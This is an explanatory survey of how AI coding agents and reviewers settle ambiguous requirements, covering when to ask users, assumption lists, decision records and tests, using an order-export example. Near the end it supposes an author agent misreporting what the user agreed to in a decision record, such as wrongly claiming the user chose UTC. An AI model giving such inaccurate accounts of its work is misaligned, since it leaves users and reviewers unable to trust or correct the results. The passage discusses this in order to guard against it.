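When the reviewer marks "date" as undetermined, the choice between the order date and the shipping date belongs to the user, or to someone the user has put in charge of that part of the work. The reviewer can't make it, because it doesn't know which date the user meant. The author agent can pass on what the user told it, but if the two never discussed the date, it doesn't know either.

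A user who receives a question about every gap will soon stop reading the questions. Some gaps need an answer before anyone uses the work, while others need only a line in the delivery note.

### Four ways to settle a gap

| Option | In the order export | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Should the file show the day of the order or the day of shipping? | A wrong guess would cost more than the interruption |
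| Accept the work and note the assumption | The delivery note mentions that the file uses order dates | A wrong guess is cheap to correct |
| Apply a stated default | A project file contains the rule that all reports use Berlin time | The same gap comes up in task after task |
| Block the work | Nobody runs the program on live data until the user answers | A wrong guess could do permanent damage |

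A default and an assumption can produce the same program, but they don't have the same authority. Someone responsible for the project wrote the default before the task began, so the reviewer can enforce it like any other requirement. An assumption is the author agent's guess, even after the agent writes it down, and a user who reads the note without replying hasn't approved it.

Noting an assumption is still much better than silently completing the task, because a user who wanted shipping dates can spot the mistake by reading one line. But the note has to be short. If it lists forty assumptions, the user may never get to the one about the date.

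### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule covers most cases. Let p be the probability that the program follows the wrong reading, R the cost of redoing the work if it does, and Q the cost of the question. Ask when

p × R > Q

Suppose asking the user a question takes ten minutes, including the interruption and the wait for a reply. There is a 30% chance that the user meant the shipping date, and correcting the export and everything that depends on it would take 120 minutes. Guessing would therefore lose an expected 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, so the question is worth asking. For the file name, there is a 5% chance that the user wants a different one, and changing it takes five minutes. The expected loss is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes, so the agent should pick a name without asking.

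All these numbers are invented, and a reviewer would have to estimate its own. Rough estimates work fairly well with this rule. Asking about the date is worthwhile whenever p is above 10/120, or about 8%. Asking about the file name is never worthwhile, because even a name that is certain to be wrong takes only five minutes to fix.

Asking several questions in one message takes less of the user's time than asking them separately, since most of the time is lost to the interruption. If leaving the time zone unspecified would waste six minutes on average, it doesn't justify a separate message. But if adding it to the message about the date takes the user only two more minutes, it should go in.

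The rule needs an adjustment when a reviewer applies it, because the author agent has already finished the work. A question then saves only the difference in time between fixing the mistake now and fixing it later. Suppose a wrong date causes 120 minutes of rework if someone finds it after the shop has started using the file, and 40 minutes if the author agent corrects it during review. Asking during review then saves an expected 0.3 × (120 − 40) = 24 minutes, which is still more than ten but less than the 36 minutes the same question would have saved at the start.

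R also covers only mistakes that somebody notices. If nobody notices the wrong dates and the accountant files a tax return with them, the consequences are much worse than losing the time it takes to regenerate the file.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a late answer helps. The study took 84 tasks from LHAW, the benchmark that removes pieces from working instructions, and supplied the missing piece after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with complete instructions. The missing piece arrived as a casual message from the user, such as one saying that the result should be in CSV format. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap.

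The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts, for five of the eleven combinations of benchmark and missing information:

| Benchmark and missing information | Complete instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
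| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, whose tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a run helped almost as much as including it in the original instructions. By 70%, supplying it no longer helped. In one task, the agents had to export data in a format for spreadsheets. When the instructions didn't name the exact format, all of them chose JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built several steps around that choice and had to discard them.

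Information about inputs lost its value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table contains the customer records can often find it by searching the database.

According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the full results mostly don't support this. Agents did worse than the baseline at both 70% and 90% in only two of the eleven combinations, and in one of those the difference was a single percentage point. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information helped in every category. Each group had only 5 to 65 pairs of task and model, so the individual percentages are rough, and some even exceed the score with complete instructions.

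Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, and V(t) is the value of learning the fact at that time:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If 60% of the work so far rests on a guess about the goal, the answer can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. The formula assumes that nobody can undo that work. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, which may be one reason late answers remained useful on SWE-Bench Pro.

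A late answer can also do harm. Gulati and colleagues describe a task in which agents producing a budget report learned only halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. The agents rescaled the existing numbers and sometimes introduced rounding errors, which left the report with a lower score than if they had never been told the rule.

In 300 further sessions, agents could choose whether to question a simulated user, and were told that critical information might be missing. They asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to mean much.

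A specification-only reviewer usually starts later than any of these points, when the author agent has finished. A team can also use the reviewer before the work begins, to read the request alone and list the open points. It would probably find the two meanings of "date" then, before the author agent has any work to redo. It might still miss the time zone until it has code to read.

### Irreversible mistakes

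The asking rule compares averages, which makes sense when a team can absorb an occasional loss and save time on other tasks, but it is a poor guide when a mistake can't be repaired.

Suppose the user had told the author agent to "remove cancelled orders". The user means from the file, but the agent could delete them from the shop's database. Give that misreading a probability of one in a thousand, and suppose that the shop would need 5,000 minutes to reconstruct the records. The expected cost is five minutes, so the rule recommends going ahead without a question. But over a thousand decisions like this one, the probability of at least one deletion is

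1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

If the shop can rebuild its records each time, skipping the questions still saves time on average. If it can't, or if the loss would close the business, the minutes saved on other decisions don't make up for the loss. The 5,000-minute figure was also misleading from the start, because an estimate of rework time means little when the work can't be redone.

Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of times they ask for help grows in proportion to the number of steps they take. Asking that often about every choice would be a heavy burden, so it helps to keep irreversible actions few. If there is a backup of the database, a mistaken deletion causes only ordinary rework, and the asking rule applies again. Where no backup is possible, the reviewer should block the action until the user has answered, even if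 the misreading seems unlikely.

### One agent lists the gaps and a person settles them

*GameLogicBench* includes a written procedure for dealing with ambiguity in tasks built on real software projects. A separate agent reads the specification and lists the places that allow more than one reading. It may not change anything or judge anything. The list goes to the task author, who settles each item in one of two ways:

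- If the ambiguity is a genuine defect, the task author corrects the specification.
- If the solver is meant to find the answer by reading the project's code, the task author leaves the text alone and records the decision.

All this happens before any agent attempts the task. The division of labour suits specification-only review because an agent can find two readings from the text alone but can't choose between them without knowing what the task is for. Since the listing agent doesn't give a verdict, it also has no reason to decide that an ambiguity is harmless so that it can approve the task.

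A related audit traces every fact the automated tests rely on. If the solver can find the fact in the project's code, the builders leave it out of the written brief. If only the brief contains it, they try to move it into the project. If it appears in neither place, they have to add it to the brief as a plain sentence. They may not test anything that only the task author knows, such as the secret file name.

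The builders also check the tests by running them on faulty programs, each missing one required capability. When a faulty program passes, someone has to decide why. If a check is missing, they add it; if the specification allows the behaviour, they record the reason. On 36 tasks, 127 of 666 faulty programs initially passed, which exposed 24 missing checks. The paper's experiments don't measure how many real defects the ambiguity review finds.

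The procedure depends on a task author who is available and candid. The person who wrote an ambiguous sentence may find its meaning obvious and dismiss the second reading. This matters less for a user's request than for a benchmark, because the user only has to say which reading they meant, and nobody else has to guess it from the text later.

### Lists of assumptions

Once someone has settled a gap, the answer has to reach the reviewer and anyone who works on the program later. One approach starts with the choices the author agent made on its own. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that gives the user a list of assumptions along with the code. A choice counts as an assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to different behaviour.

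For example, a user asks for a login system. The generated program hashes passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure, and keeps sessions in memory, so they disappear when the program stops. The user requested neither choice. The system lists each assumption with a description, a reason, the alternatives, the lines of code involved, a confidence score and a severity rating. The user can confirm the assumption or select an alternative, and the system then rewrites only the code that depends on it.

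Wu tested the system on 180 short tasks with 676 known assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.82 when a match only had to name the right category, such as error handling. When the description also had to identify the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. Some records were false. For example, one listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens when the code contained no expiry. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and people checked it for only 30 of the tasks.

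Changing an assumption afterwards proved risky. The targeted rewrite changed less code than the alternatives, with an edit distance of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for regenerating the program. But only 83% of the rewritten programs were valid Python, compared with 100% for the other methods, mainly because one choice often depended on another. For example, replacing MD5 with a better method could break the code that handled wrong passwords. A reviewer should therefore recheck the whole result after the user changes an answer, including the points it has already approved.

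This list would omit the two-year limit in the order export, as would the list of extra choices that Councilman and colleagues proposed. The records document what the model assumed but have no field for the user's reply or its date, so a team that wants a history of the user's decisions has to add those fields.

### Decisions with tests attached

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, an experimental coding assistant that asks the user yes-or-no questions about a planned feature and saves the answers as decisions in a list called the Decision Bank. The user can edit or withdraw an answer at any time and can add decisions that the assistant didn't ask about. For each decision, Aporia writes a set of tests and runs them when it builds the feature.

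The paper's example is a website for managing conference papers. Aporia prompts the programmer to decide whether the site should hide reviewers' identities from authors. He answers yes, and the question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' identities from reviewers, so he adds that in a comment. A record of only the "yes" would omit this second requirement.

Fourteen programmers added features to an existing program, with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. When they used Aporia, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely. Kasibatla and colleagues also found that Aporia's questions worked best when they fitted what the programmer was already thinking about and referred to the existing code. In earlier trials, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so Aporia shows five at a time.

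The study examined only the people who made the decisions, but a later reviewer could also use the tests. Each test belongs to a particular decision, so a failed test shows which decision the program violates. However, the agent writes the tests itself, and if it misunderstood the answer, the tests and the program may contain the same mistake. Aporia adds a short summary of inputs and expected outputs to each test so that the user can catch this.

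### Examples that the user confirms

A user can also settle a gap by approving an example. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It turns those inputs into tests and asks the user whether each expected result is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and the system discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

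Suppose a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder proposes that the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user rejects this, which establishes that the result should contain each number only once. The user didn't have to know in advance that the request was ambiguous, or word a correction.

Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of generated programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84% and reduced their reported mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the improvement may be smaller on a large project.

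For the order export, one test could contain an order placed on 30 June and shipped on 2 July. The user would confirm that the file should show 30 June. Another test could contain ten delivered orders and two cancelled ones, with ten rows as the expected result. Once the user has approved that test, a specification-only reviewer that can read and run it has good reason not to report the cancelled orders as missing.

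Examples may occasionally reveal requirements that nobody thought to ask about. If a test customer had an order from five years ago, the user might see it in the expected output and remember the two-year limit. TiCoder would produce such an example only by luck, because it looks for inputs on which programs disagree, and every program that follows the request would include the old order.

A *contract* is a condition that the program has to meet on every run, so it covers many cases, while an example covers only one. The agreement about cancelled orders could become the contract that no row has the status "cancelled". Lahiri recommends checking that a contract accepts every example the user has approved, and that it rejects those examples after somebody alters the output. The contract about cancelled orders passes the first check but fails the second if the altered file has nine rows instead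 of ten, because none of the nine is cancelled. A second contract, that every order that isn't cancelled appears exactly once, would catch the missing row.

### Stored sessions

The easiest way to preserve decisions is to save the whole conversation, as SpecStory does, and perhaps link it to the resulting code, as in SWE-chat. The saved conversation contains the user's exact words in order, and nobody has to decide at the time which remarks will matter.

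Session transcripts are a good archive but a poor specification. A long session contains abandoned ideas, reversed decisions and many messages that make no sense without the one before. Lindley and colleagues had this problem with their own meeting transcripts. A shorter record that points back into the stored session serves both purposes. The reviewer reads the record, and anyone who doubts an entry can look up the exchange.

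### What to write down

For the agreement about cancelled orders, a useful entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The export leaves out cancelled orders |
| User's own words | "No, leave those out", in reply to a question about including cancelled orders |
| Date | 4 March, 10:42 |
| Requirement it changes | "all of a customer's orders" |

Quoting the user lets someone check the recorded decision against the conversation. The quote needs enough of the surrounding exchange to make sense, because "No, leave those out" doesn't show what "those" refers to. If the user later changes their mind, the date shows which entry applies.

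People will probably forget the last field most often, but it matters most to a reviewer. A reviewer who sees a request for all orders and a note that excludes some of them could report a conflict, unless the field shows that the note replaces part of the request. The rest of the request still applies, so the file must include every order that the customer didn't cancel.

Where possible, somebody should also correct the request itself. A corrected request such as "Export all of a customer's orders except cancelled ones" needs no explanation, and the entry then serves as a record of how the request changed.

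### What to give the reviewer

A team can give the reviewer the specification alone, the specification with a decision record, or the specification with the full conversation. The choice affects several points in the order export:

| Situation | Specification only | With decision record | With full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user agreed to leave out cancelled orders, and the program does | False rejection | Approval, if there is an entry | Approval, if the reviewer finds the exchange |
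| The user agreed, but the author agent forgot and exported all twelve | False acceptance | Rejection, if there is an entry | Rejection, if the reviewer finds the exchange |
| The author agent claims, wrongly, that the user chose UTC | Undetermined | False acceptance, unless somebody checks the entry | Undetermined, if the reviewer looks for the user's reply |
| Nobody discussed the date | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
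| Nobody mentioned the two-year limit | False acceptance | False acceptance | False acceptance |

The argument for giving the reviewer only the specification and the work is that the author agent can then influence the reviewer only through the work. This also tests whether the request makes sense without the conversation, which matters if other people will maintain the program. The false rejection in the first row is useful here because it exposes an outdated sentence in the specification. It does damage only if the author agent treats the finding as an instruction and puts the cancelled orders back.

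The full conversation is unsummarised, so it includes decisions that someone might have forgotten to record. It is also the only one of the three that lets the reviewer catch a broken promise that was never written in any document. But it contains all the author agent's justifications, which a fresh reviewer is meant to avoid, and the reviewer may overlook one short reply in a long transcript.

A decision record gives the reviewer the user's choices without most of the arguments. It is the most attractive of the three options in principle, but its accuracy depends on the writer. The author agent is the obvious choice to write it because it was present for every decision, but its account of what was agreed is still unverified. A reviewer that trusts a mistaken entry will approve the error with more confidence than if it had seen only the request.

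### Checking the record against the user's messages

Someone other than the author agent therefore has to compare the record with what the user wrote. Software can start by checking that each quotation appears in a message the user sent at the stated time. This catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. For example, the user might have written "leave those out" about a column in a different report.

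A second agent can handle the rest. It reads each quotation alongside the question the user was answering, decides whether the words support the entry, and looks for later messages that reverse it. It should also search the user's other messages for decisions that have no entry, since checking existing entries can't reveal missing ones. This agent sees part of the conversation, but the reviewer receives only the entries that passed.

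The checking agent will make mistakes too. In the study of 20,574 coding sessions, nearly half of the breakdowns a model first extracted failed a later check against the evidence. For a short record, the user may be the better checker, because they know what they agreed to and can read five entries in a minute.

A team can also give the reviewer the inputs in sequence. The reviewer first works from the specification alone and writes down its findings. It then receives the checked record and rechecks the points it found violated or undetermined. It must also recheck every requirement that an entry changes, even one it found met. Otherwise it would still approve the file with all twelve orders, which matches the original sentence.

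No experiment seems to compare the three inputs on the same work. The closest studies suggest that more context doesn't automatically help. Song's fresh reviewer scored slightly higher than a subagent that knew the context, and none of the six reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested did best with the author agent's full record of its work. But neither study was built around decisions that existed only in a conversation, so neither could measure the main benefit of letting a reviewer see that conversation.

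A direct test would start with real sessions in which the users had settled some points after writing the request. The users would judge the finished work, and the same reviewer model would then review it with each of the three inputs. The decision record would need two versions, one as the author agent wrote it and one after checking. Giving the reviewer the full conversation should help most on points the user settled in the chat, and do the most harm where the author agent had argued persuasively for a mistake. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.
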